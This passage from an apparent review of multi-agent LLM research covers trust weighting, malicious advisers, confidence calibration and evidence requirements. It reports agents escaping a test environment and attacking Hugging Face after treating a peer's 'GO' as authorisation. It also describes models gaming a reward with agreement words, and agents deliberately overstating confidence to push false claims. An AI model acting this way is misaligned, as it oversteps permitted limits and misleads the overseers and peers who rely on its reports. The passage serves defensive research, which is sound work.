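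The filter also blocked 7% to 10% of messages in attack-free runs that ended in a correct answer. He et al. write that accuracy without an attack dropped by less than 2%, but their table shows the error rate rising by 0.8 to 4.1 points.

A further rule removes any agent if the filter flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. It removed every attacker and no honest agent. The rule cut the interception attack's success rate to 2.5% or less, but added little to the filter's effect on the other attacks.

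These attackers misbehaved all the time, so they are easy to catch from their track records. The researchers also say their analysis centres on malicious messages. If an honest agent makes a mistake in a clear, relevant and fluent message, the message breaks only the factual standard, so catching it depends on the factual classifier and its web search.

### Choosing whom to listen to

A system can also use trust weights to choose which agents talk to each other. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) proposes DySCo, in which each agent hears from only a few others in each round. DySCo scores every possible link by adding up the sender's trust weight, its stated confidence, how far its answer differs from the receiver's, and how relevant its role is, then subtracting a penalty for the resources used to read the message. The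 receiver hears from the senders with the highest scores. At the end, each agent's vote counts in proportion to its trust weight times its stated confidence.

Six agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, answered 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each agent heard from two others per round.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens per question (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3 | 0.4 |
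| Everyone hears everyone | 82.0 | 14.8 |
| Two random senders | 80.5 | 4.2 |
| Two most trusted senders | 81.8 | 4.2 |
| DySCo | 84.3 | 4.5 |
| DySCo without trust weights | 81.5 | about 4.5 |

DySCo's clearest benefit is that it used about 70% fewer tokens than full debate. Its accuracy gain of 2.3 points is about seven questions out of 300. Choosing senders by trust alone did little better than choosing them at random. Trust seems to help mainly when combined with the disagreement term, because an agent learns little from a reliable peer that already agrees with it.

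The trust weight depends partly on a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning and partly on how well the agent agrees with the majority. The agreement part penalises a lone agent that is right. Gou and Liu also warn of a rich-get-richer effect, in which agents that happen to be right early on receive more and more of the attention, so they suggest occasionally listening to less trusted agents.

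### Following advice that looks bad

All these methods assume that bad advice does damage because nobody recognises it as bad. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often follow advice they can tell is bad.

They were partly motivated by the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

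The experiments used four web navigation tasks, ten online commerce tasks and ten code merging tasks. In web navigation, an agent follows links to a safe video game download and has to avoid viruses on pages that the researchers copied from real malware sites. In online commerce, it picks the best of four listings for the same item, one of which is a real scam. In code merging, it chooses among four proposed changes to a program, only one of which properly fixes a security hole, without being able to run the code.

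Six models acted as the agent: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5, which knew the correct solution, acted as the adviser. It was instructed either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice, and its messages were presented to the agent as suggestions from an external adviser. In one commerce task, four sellers offered classic cars, and one of them asked about $40,000 for a convertible, much less than the other three wanted. The helpful adviser warned that this price was suspiciously low, while the malicious one presented it as a saving.

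Without advice, the agents solved 71.2% of the tasks on average. Malicious advice cut this by 40.6 points to 30.6%, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9 points to 91.1%. Malicious advice lowered scores most in web navigation (−50.0 points) and online commerce (−46.1), and less in code merging (−25.8). Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to 0% in web navigation but lost only 10 points in code merging. Being good at a task gave little protection. A model's score without advice correlated only weakly with its score under malicious advice (0.28, not statistically significant).

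Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the action the adviser recommended, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Harmful recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones +0.54, and all six models told the two apart. The researchers conclude that the agents can evaluate advice but don't do so unless something prompts them to. They suspect that training models to satisfy users makes them naively trusting, which is plausible but untested here. However, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful actions an average of only −0.17, and the models rated even the correct links in web navigation barely above zero (+0.05). The averages also don't show how often a model rated an action badly and then took it.

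### A harness for advice

If a model can recognize a bad action but still gets talked into it, a system can have the model judge the action without seeing the adviser's words. Robinson and colleagues built such a system, which they call a vigilance harness. It calls the model three times at each step. One call extracts the recommended action from the advice. Another rates that action with a value v between −1 and 1, without seeing the advice. The third chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

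The harness keeps an estimate λ of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the chance of seeing such a recommendation from a benevolent adviser and the remainder as the chance of seeing it from a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability that the adviser is benevolent, and λ moves part of the way towards it:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (Bayesian probability − λ)

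If the adviser and the agent prefer different actions, the harness uses the adviser's action when λ is larger than τ, the agent's estimated ability to solve the task alone.

Suppose τ is 0.7 and a new adviser recommends an action that the model rates at 0.8. The Bayesian probability is 0.9 and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.66, which is still below τ, so the agent keeps its own choice. When λ starts at 0.5, one recommendation can't move it above 0.75 or below 0.25. With τ at 0.7, the agent follows a new adviser's first recommendation only if the model rates the action above 0.89.

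The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The warning is a sentence in the agent's prompt stating that a recommendation can be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it believes the recommendation is correct.

| | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, no protection | 30.6 | 91.1 |
| Adviser, warning in the prompt | 48.7 | 75.5 |
| Adviser, vigilance harness | 66.9 | 73.9 |
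| No adviser | 71.2 | 71.2 |

The harness removes about 90% of the harm from malicious advice, much more than the warning does, but it also removes about 86% of the benefit of good advice. An agent with the harness does only 2.7 points better with a perfect adviser than with none, although Robinson and colleagues say the harness largely retains the benefit. When half the advice is malicious, an agent solves 70.4% of tasks with the harness and 71.2% by ignoring the adviser. By these figures, the harness is the best of the four options only when between about 61% and 68% of the advice is benevolent, and then by less than half a point.

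The choice of τ explains much of this. Online commerce and code merging involve a single decision, so λ has no time to rise. Robinson and colleagues tried other values of τ, and the results on these two tasks closely match what comparing λ with τ predicts. At τ = 0.2, which is lower than any value λ can reach in one step, the agents solved none of the tasks under malicious advice and all of them under benevolent advice. At 0.8, λ could never get high enough for the harness to follow advice, and the agents scored 67% to 70% either way, about what they score alone. At 0.5, the harness follows any advice with a positive rating, and the agents solved 55% to 58% of the tasks under malicious advice and 93% to 100% under benevolent advice. If both kinds of advice are equally common, this is a much better tradeoff than the main setting gives.

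So the models' ratings are useful, at least where the models rate well. In web navigation, the models rated even correct links near zero, and a τ of 0.5 left the agents far worse off than having no adviser. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the models rated harmful moves less accurately, and the simple warning beat the harness under malicious advice.

The exact numbers deserve little weight because there were so few tasks. Each web task accounts for a quarter of a model's web score. The adviser was also always perfectly informed and either helpful or hostile, whereas most peers in a working team are sincere and sometimes wrong.

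### When the record misleads

Reputation helps little at first because credibility scoring gives every agent the same starting score and DySCo gives every agent the same starting trust weight, so the first votes are effectively equal. The rule for removing attackers needs 20 queries. An agent that returns under a new name also starts again with no record.

A good record can also make a model more likely to accept a bad claim. This happened with wrong peers in BenchForm, and it can happen in the vigilance harness. After four recommendations that the model rates at 0.8, λ reaches 0.90. If the adviser then recommends an action that the model rates at −0.5, about the average for harmful actions in the study, λ falls only to 0.87, and with τ at 0.7 the harness carries out the action. A safer rule would refuse any action with a clearly negative rating, whoever recommends it.

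Teams that store records of past work face a related problem. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, found that a misleading claim swayed agents far more when it came from the record of a past team success than when an agent made it directly. A team can succeed even if some statements in its record are false, so a shared memory should track who made each claim, and agents shouldn't treat the team's success as confirmation of the whole record.

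*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tests peer memory under favourable conditions, because the grades came from reference answers. Six agents worked on questions that require two passages of text. Two agents each held one of the passages, the other four held irrelevant ones, and no agent knew which passages the others had. In each of three rounds, every agent picked an agent, read its answer and revised its own, and a learning algorithm kept statistics on which choices had worked well. After 40 questions, the researchers saved these statistics and compared agents that kept them for the next 40 questions with agents that started afresh, in 12 paired runs for each of two models.

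The memory helped agents choose better peers to consult, but their final answers did not detectably improve. Regret, the reward agents missed by not choosing the peer that turned out best on average, fell by 7.4% with Qwen3-32B and by 6.0% with Gemma 4 31B. Agents also consulted peers with real evidence more often, by 4.9 and 4.1 percentage points. Answer scores, which measured word overlap with the correct answer on a 100-point scale, changed by −1.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 for Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0). In a further experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers moved the evidence to different agents after the learning phase. They could not tell whether this made the old memory harmful, because the interval again included zero.

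The experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain. A shift of four or five points in which peers agents consult may also be too small to show up in the answers. The agents exchanged only answers, not the passages behind them. An agent that picks the right peer still has to recognise that the peer's answer is better than its own, and it can't check that from a trust record alone.

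## Does it help when agents state how confident they are?

A trust weight applies equally to all of an agent's answers, but an agent that is right 70% of the time may be nearly sure of some answers and guessing at others. If it states its confidence in each answer, its peers can rely on the ones it is sure of and discount the rest. In debates between two different models, sharing confidence raised accuracy by about two points on average, and by more than three when the system first corrected the confidence scores. Among copies of one small model, the stated confidence scores carried almost no information.

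An agent's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches the agent's accuracy. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. An agent that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 30 percentage points.

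Calibration alone doesn't make an agent's stated confidence useful. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its peers can't tell from this which of its answers to trust. Its confidence also needs to discriminate, meaning it is higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) measures calibration and discrimination separately for this reason.

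### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, asked for one from 0 to 100 and also tried calculating confidence from token probabilities. They multiplied the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens in its final answer, then took the nth root for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers wouldn't score lower just for being long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the confidence is 0.6. The second method needs access to the token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

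Both kinds of score tend to be too high. Across three models and four benchmarks, the calibration error of the stated numbers ranged from 14 to 69 points.

A system can correct this by recalibrating the scores on held-out data, meaning questions with known answers that it doesn't use for anything else. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to them:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × raw score + B))

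A and B are the values that best predict which held-out answers were right. Histogram binning, a cruder method, groups the held-out answers by score and replaces each new score with the accuracy of its group. If answers with scores of 90 to 100 were right 62% of the time, every new score in that range becomes 62%.

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the final answers in all 16 of Lin and Hooi's comparisons. Histogram binning increased the calibration error of stated confidence in five of eight comparisons.

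### An overconfident peer

ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal introduced in 2023, was an early system built on stated confidence. Its agents shared their answers and confidence scores with each other, and the final vote weighted each answer by its confidence. ReConcile lowered the scores by a fixed rule. Lin and Hooi object that such a rule ignores differences in what the models know and how reliable they are.

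In one example of what can go wrong, an agent states 95% confidence in the wrong answer to a two-option question, while two other agents state 60% confidence in the right one. The table compares four ways of counting their votes.

| How the system counts confidence | Wrong option | Right option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the stated confidence | 2.94 | 0.81 | Wrong |
| Stated confidence, simply added up | 0.95 | 1.20 | Right |
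| Log-odds, with confidence capped at 80% | 1.39 | 0.81 | Wrong |
| Log-odds, with the 95% corrected to 55% | 0.20 | 0.81 | Right |

Weighting each agent's vote by the log-odds of its stated confidence works best when those confidences are accurate, but it can make the group less accurate when they aren't. Suppose one of three agents states 95% confidence on every question but is right only 55% of the time, while the other two state 60% and are right 60% of the time, and all three err independently. If votes are weighted by stated confidence, the group always follows the overconfident agent and is right 55% of the time. If they are weighted by actual accuracy instead, any two agents that agree outvote the third, and the group is right 62.4% of the time.

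Adding up the raw numbers gives the right result here. As with credibility scores, though, the two weaker agents would still win if the 95% were accurate.

The cap in the third row comes from *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which treats any confidence of 80% or more as 80%. They adopted ReConcile's idea because they had found that self-assured agents tend to dominate debates. They use the scores to decide which agents hear each other, then take a plain majority vote at the end. In a log-odds vote, an uncapped agent that states 95% outweighs seven agents at 60%, while a capped one outweighs three. Without a cap, an agent that states 100% has infinite weight, so no number of less confident peers could overrule it.

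### Sharing confidence between different models

When GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 debated and only one of them started with the correct answer, they agreed on that answer less than half the time. Lin and Hooi built a debate system, ConfMAD, to address this failure. It attaches a confidence score to every argument. The two agents answer separately, then take turns speaking for two more rounds. Each agent is prompted to pay special attention to the scores and to examine low-confidence answers further. If they still disagree at the end, the system takes the answer with the higher confidence.

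They paired GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 70B and with Phi-4. The benchmarks were BIGGSM (long arithmetic problems), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), MMLU and MATH (competition mathematics), with 400 to 2,000 test questions each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Partner and benchmark | No confidence | Stated, raw | Stated, Platt-scaled | Token probability, raw | Token probability, Platt-scaled |
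|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama, MMLU | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama, MATH | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 74.7 |
| Phi, BIG-Bench Hard | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Phi, MMLU | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 83.5 |
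| Phi, MATH | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 |

Averaged over the eight rows, raw stated confidence adds 2.4 points, and Platt scaling adds another 1.2. Raw token probabilities add 1.7 points, and Platt scaling adds another 1.6. On MATH, however, the raw scores did about as well as the scaled ones or slightly better.

The comparison is slightly biased toward confidence, because the version without it settled disagreements between the two agents at random. But this explains little of the gain. With Platt-scaled stated confidence, the average accuracy of the agents' own final answers rose by 3.3 points, so most of the improvement happened during the discussion. On BIGGSM, Phi-4 still did better alone, at 76.0%, than in any of the debates.

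Recalibration matters because two models may use the same confidence scale differently. When GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 gave different answers to a BIG-Bench Hard question in the first round, and one was right, the right one had the higher raw stated confidence 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. After Platt scaling, the figure was 58%, which is still a weak signal. The scaling used 1,000 extra questions with known answers from the same benchmark. Lin and Hooi did not test whether a correction learned on one kind of question works on another.

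Elahi and colleagues got much less favourable results when they ran their own versions of ConfMAD and ordinary debate. They used smaller open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on college-level MMLU questions, yes-or-no reading questions, hate-speech detection and two tasks about identifying an author's stance. They measured performance by weighted F1, which is similar to accuracy but accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Compared with the better agent working alone, ConfMAD with stated confidence gained 4.4 points on MMLU and lost between 2.8 and 7.3 points on the other four tasks. Sharing confidence changed the results of ordinary debate by less than a point on every task, so it did not prevent the losses on those four tasks, where the labels are more open to interpretation.

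### Combining two confidences into one

Elahi and colleagues propose using confidence to limit when discussion can change an answer. Two agents each answer, read the other's reasoning and answer again. The system accepts an agent's new answer only if the agent's confidence has risen by more than a threshold learned from validation data. Otherwise it keeps the first answer. The method avoided the large losses from debate, scoring between 0.9 points below and 3.4 points above the better agent alone.

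The system then calculates a confidence for the final answer. If the agents agree, it adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the other's log-odds. Two agents that agree with 80% confidence each would give 94%. But adding log-odds assumes that the agents' errors are independent, and two agents that have just read each other's reasoning repeat much of the same evidence. The system therefore multiplies the total by a discount fitted to validation data. The median discount was 0.65, which reduces the 94% to 86%. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, and discounting roughly halved the calibration error for the main version of the method.

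The discount corrects the reported confidence without changing which answer is chosen, because it shrinks both sides of a disagreement equally. It helps in deciding whether to act on the team's answer or ask for another check.

### Ten copies, all certain

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten copies of the same model and found their confidence scores nearly worthless. The three models, all small, were Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, every other test used 100 questions, and each test ran three times.

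Each of the ten copies gave a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and then revised its answer twice. In the debate, the copies read each other's answers, confidence scores and shortened explanations, with the most confident first. They were warned in the prompt that the others might be wrong. In isolated self-correction, each copy got the same request to reconsider and its own earlier answer, but nothing from its peers. In a further control, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of extra text alone. All three arrangements ended with a vote among the ten copies. Apart from being shown to peers in the debate, the confidence scores were used only to set the reading order and break ties.

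The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average number of tokens used per question.

| Model and questions | One copy, one try | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Debate | Tokens, self-correction | Tokens, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 5,335 | 17,809 |
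| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 | 6,170 | 17,401 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 12,831 | 28,631 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 7,009 | 18,723 |

Self-correction beat debate in every row and used less than half as many tokens. For Qwen and Ministral, debate did significantly worse than the better of the two controls. The differences for Llama were too small to be conclusive. In five of the six rows, the copies did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about the problem they were solving.

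Ministral's failure on GSM-Hard was the most extreme result. After reading their peers' responses, its copies abandoned correct answers 70% of the time. In 100 of its 300 attempts, self-correction reached the right answer and debate did not, and in 56 of those 100, most of the copies had been right before the debate. Unrelated reasoning also hurt this model badly, so persuasion explains only part of the failure. Qwen's copies corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, but they improved even more when they revised alone.

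The confidence scores could not have helped any of these teams much. When copies of Ministral debated GSM-Hard problems, they stated 98.1% confidence on average, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. In the first round, before any discussion, between 78.5% and 95.6% of all scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten copies stated the same number, so weighting their votes by confidence would be the same as counting them equally. Confidence was only weakly correlated with being right, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.17.

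Debate weakened this already weak signal. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's copies were 4.2 points more confident when right than when wrong after revising alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after a debate. The gap also shrank for the other two models. One likely reason is that copies that join the majority base their confidence on how many others agree, whether or not the majority is right.

These were small models, and the researchers tried only one wording of the request to revise. In a preliminary run on GSM-Hard with the larger Qwen2.5 32B, debate still scored lower than self-correction (58.6% versus 63.0%). With more random sampling, Qwen 7B's debate once beat self-correction by 1.7 points on MMLU-Hard, but the difference was not statistically significant. A single Qwen copy told to work carefully and check its answer matched the ten-copy self-correction on MMLU-Hard, using 619 tokens instead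 of 6,170.

Lin and Hooi's scores were more informative for at least two reasons. Their agents were different models, so a difference in confidence could reflect a difference in knowledge, and Platt scaling put their scores on a common scale. Platt scaling can do little when every agent states a confidence of 100, because it corrects equal scores by the same amount.

### Training models to state and use confidence

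If agents merely count their peers' answers, discussion leaves their expected belief in the correct answer unchanged, as Choi and colleagues showed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that this changes if agents weight each answer by its confidence and confidence tends to be higher for correct answers. Under those conditions, each round of discussion moves an agent's belief in the correct answer as follows:

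new belief = λ × old belief + (1 − λ) × share of all stated confidence that backs the correct answer

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the agent accumulates evidence. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time and states an average confidence of 8 out of 10 when right and 6 when wrong. Then the correct answer gets 4.8 ÷ 7.2 = 67% of the confidence, and belief in it drifts upwards from 60%. Qwen's debate figures on GSM-Hard imply almost no such drift. Its copies were right 56.1% of the time and 2.4 points more confident when right, so the correct answer would get about 56.7% of the confidence.

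The researchers therefore trained models to produce a larger difference. They used copies of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the training had two parts:

1. To teach the expression of confidence, they rewarded the model for matching a score from 0 to 10 to its accuracy. They had to pick difficult questions, because on easy ones the model was nearly always right and learned to answer 10 every time.
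2. To teach the use of confidence, they showed the model its peers' answers and scores and rewarded it for a correct revised answer as well as a calibrated score.

In the second part, the models learned to ignore their peers and print only a final answer. The researchers stopped this with an extra reward for words such as "I agree" and "skeptical". That reward makes a model write as if it is weighing its peers' arguments, but doesn't ensure that the model actually weighs them.

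Training made the confidence scores considerably more informative. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Calibration error fell from 22 to 15 points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama, but remained substantial.

Five trained copies then debated for five rounds on six benchmarks. On average, they beat an ordinary debate by 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama. They beat a majority vote among five independent copies by only 1.3 and 2.5 points, and the vote needs just one round and no training.

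Even that margin comes only partly from confidence, because the training also rewarded correct answers. Zhu and colleagues trained another version without the confidence reward and compared the two in debates that began with a deliberately varied set of answers. The confidence reward added about 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

These debates all concern single questions, while a peer in a working team usually reports on a task with many steps. If a coding agent is 95% sure of each of ten steps, the chance that all ten are right is 60% if its errors are independent and 95% if they always occur together. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict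 success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

### Agents that exaggerate on purpose

All of these experiments study agents that misjudge their own accuracy. An agent that is controlled by an attacker, or that was rewarded in training for winning arguments, could deliberately exaggerate its confidence. Hussain and Nielbo found that claims of absolute certainty persuade less than plain answers, but this offers little protection because the exaggerated number would still weight the agent's vote.

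Recalibration works well for agents that exaggerate consistently. If an agent always states 95% and is right 55% of the time, the system learns to treat its 95% as 55%. But this depends on the agent behaving the same way later. If an agent reports honestly during calibration and then states 95% for a false claim, the system still gives that 95% full weight. Capping confidence limits the damage any single agent can do, but as the example showed, an agent capped at 80% can still outvote two honest ones.

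Token probabilities are harder to fake than a confidence number the agent writes, because the system reads them from the model. However, they measure how predictable the answer was given the preceding text. An agent told to argue for a wrong option would probably assign that option a high probability after writing the argument.

The reward that Zhu and colleagues used comes closest to a real safeguard. It equals the logarithm of the stated confidence when the answer is right, and the logarithm of one minus the confidence when it is wrong. An agent gets the best average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For example, an agent that is right 55% of the time loses 0.69 per answer on average if it states 55%, and 1.38 if it states 95%. A running system could score its agents this way and give less weight to those that lose the most. But it can only score answers that something else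 later verifies, and an agent that prioritizes getting one false claim accepted over its score could still overstate its confidence.

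## What changes when an agent must see evidence before accepting a claim?

Trust weights and stated confidence help an agent decide how far to believe a peer. Under an evidence rule, the agent relies less on belief and accepts a claim only if it comes with material the agent can inspect. Several researchers have designed formats for this evidence, but hardly anyone has measured whether they improve agents' decisions. The best measurements come from a game in which agents followed an evidence rule at first and then persuaded themselves to abandon it. Training one model to keep the rule cut mutual approvals without evidence from 65% of episodes to 1%. The training also made the agents reject far more correct work when the evidence couldn't reach them.

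### From assertion to evidence

A testing agent can report the failed leap-year test in at least four ways.

| What it sends | Example | What the coding agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion | "The leap-year test fails." | Judge the sender |
| A reason | "The function treats 2100 as a leap year." | Judge whether this sounds right |
| A citation | "See line 40 of last night's test log." | Open the log, if it has access and bothers to |
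| Checkable evidence | The test file, the command and the output | Run the test again |

Sometimes a sender's reason is also evidence that the receiving agent can check. If the coding agent can read the function and see how it handles the year 2100, or can follow every step of a proof, it no longer needs to trust the sender.

By Bayes' rule, an explanation adds little evidence when an agent can explain false claims almost as convincingly as true ones. Suppose a testing agent reports bugs to a coding agent and can write a convincing explanation for 95% of its true reports and 90% of its false ones. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that a bug is real by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If the coding agent reruns a test that fails 98% of the time when the bug is real and 2% of the time when it isn't, a failure multiplies the odds by 49.

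Language models write fluent explanations for almost anything, so the 1.06 is probably closer to the usual case. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) collects supporting findings from other researchers. Models' written reasoning can misstate what drove their answers. Answers can stay the same when experimenters cut the reasoning short or corrupt it. Models trained to reason usually don't mention the hints they used. An explanation from a peer may therefore reveal little about how the peer reached its answer. Hussain and Nielbo's one-line reason contained no information, yet it made models conform slightly more.

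Models react to a citation even when nobody opens it. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026) gave three older models false claims, some with a random citation attached. The share of GPT-4o mini's responses that counted as hallucinations rose from 24% without a citation to 64% with a random one. Citations related in meaning to the claim also raised the rate, but by less.

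A citation can also make a model reject a true claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models with real and fabricated citations, and both kinds increased errors. Fabricated citations increased errors most when attached to true claims, which models denied 3 to 22 percentage points more often than when they had no citation. The prestige of the cited venue made no difference, and larger or more capable models were no less affected.

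Citations made Llama, Claude and GPT models less likely to go along with a false claim, but made Gemma models and Phi-4 more likely to. The Llama, Claude and GPT models also rejected more true claims, so for them a citation seems to have worked like an instruction to be skeptical. The paper recommends that models treat a citation as evidence, not authority. In practice, this means opening the source and checking that it exists, contains what the peer reported and is relevant to the claim.

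### Formats that make a claim show its support

Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, proposes a shared publication record for the AI agents of a laboratory or research project, because agents can fabricate citations and misread genuine ones. Nobody can alter an item after an agent publishes it, so a correction has to be a new item. Every claim in a published argument must link to evidence, depend on other claims in the argument, or be labelled an assumption.

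A Ground is a link to a specific piece of evidence, such as one cell in a data table or one sentence in a paper, with a written explanation of how that evidence bears on the claim. It can also state a criterion, a result that would have counted against the claim. An agent may link only to material that its publisher has declared to be evidence, and validation software can reject any other link. Messages between agents never qualify as evidence. In the billing example, an agent could support a claim by linking to the testing agent's published test log, but not to its message that a test failed.

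The one exception is that an agent may cite the main conclusion of an earlier argument without going through the evidence again. Pratt allows this because redoing all earlier work for every new claim would be inefficient. The later claim inherits any mistake in the earlier one, though the link lets a reader trace it.

Separate Grounds also help a reader notice when two pieces of support come from one source. In Pratt's worked example, an agent concludes from an invented study of lung cancer cells that such cells need a gene called MYC to keep growing. The claim has two Grounds, which are the result of experiments on four cell lines and the sentence in the paper that extends that result to the whole tumour type. The agent notes in its written rationale that both come from the same paper. A reader who only counted Grounds would mistake one study for two separate pieces of support, just as one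 might mistake three copies of a peer for three independent peers. The links can also show that arguments by two different agents go back to the same dataset.

Pratt has released working software but reports no experiment. Nobody yet knows whether agents that read such a record accept fewer false claims, or how often they follow the links. The software can check that a link works and that a required field isn't empty. It can't assess the quality of the explanation in the field, which Pratt leaves to the agents and researchers who read it. He expects that having to write an explanation will make an agent think about it, which is plausible but untested.

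*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) uses a stricter format for debates on questions with no settled answer, such as whether free will exists. Each claim must list its assumptions, its evidence, and the steps from these to its conclusion. It must also make at least one prediction and specify a test and the result that would decide it. In one debate, an agent claimed that people generally have free will in the sense that they respond to reasons. It proposed giving people new reasons during decision tasks and would count the claim as refuted if more than 95% of choices stayed the same.

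Every claim and piece of evidence has a strength between 0 and 1, and a claim can't be stronger than its weakest support. Software then calculates the strength of the agent's whole position:

strength = average strength of its claims × n / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of claims the agent has not withdrawn. The free-will agent ended with three claims at 0.47, 0.50 and 0.50, which average 0.49 and give 0.49 × 3/4 = 0.37. An existing claim gets stronger only when a separate judge model decides that it has survived an opponent's challenge, so the agent can't simply declare a higher number.

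These numbers reflect the evidence only loosely. Suppose a claim rests on one study with a strength of 0.8, and the agent adds an independent study with a strength of 0.5 that also supports it. The claim is now better supported, but the rule lowers its maximum strength from 0.8 to 0.5. The formula also gives a position a higher strength when more claims support it, even if they all rest on the same study. One claim at 0.8 gives a strength of 0.40, and four give 0.64.

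Giovannelli and Kent tested their system under different settings, using OpenAI's o4-mini for every debater and the judge. For each setting, they ran ten debates on free will between an empiricist agent and a supernaturalist agent. The empiricist won when the judge scored logic, but the supernaturalist won with similar arguments when the judge scored only ethics. Adding a third debater with another outlook made the final positions more consistent across runs. None of the experiments used a question with a known right answer or removed the evidence requirements for comparison, so the requirements' effect on accuracy is unknown. Agents also never open a cited source or run a proposed test during the debate, so convincing but invented evidence could be accepted. A debate with two agents and five rounds cost about $2.

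Other designs require evidence before an agent changes its mind or acts. In *Belief Engine*, a separate module extracts candidate arguments from each message, scores them and merges near-duplicates before any of them can shift the agent's opinion. This should stop a peer from gaining influence by repeating itself. Chang and Chang propose that a system record the claim, the evidence, what is missing and a verdict before it saves a memory or approves a plan. In their illustration, a model confidently predicts that a flood rescue plan will succeed, but its own scores show that it has little data on such situations. The system delays the plan and sends a drone to look. Chang and Chang leave an evaluation for later.

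### A rule that costs points to follow

These formats help only if agents refuse claims presented without support. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this with a peer-verification game, which *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on.

Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each one, every agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then reviews the other's work. An agent must reject the work unless it has received the peer's complete work log. But the agents have only five rounds of messages with at most 200 characters each, or about 1,000 characters in total, and the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule always requires rejection. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each writes a private note to use in later episodes.

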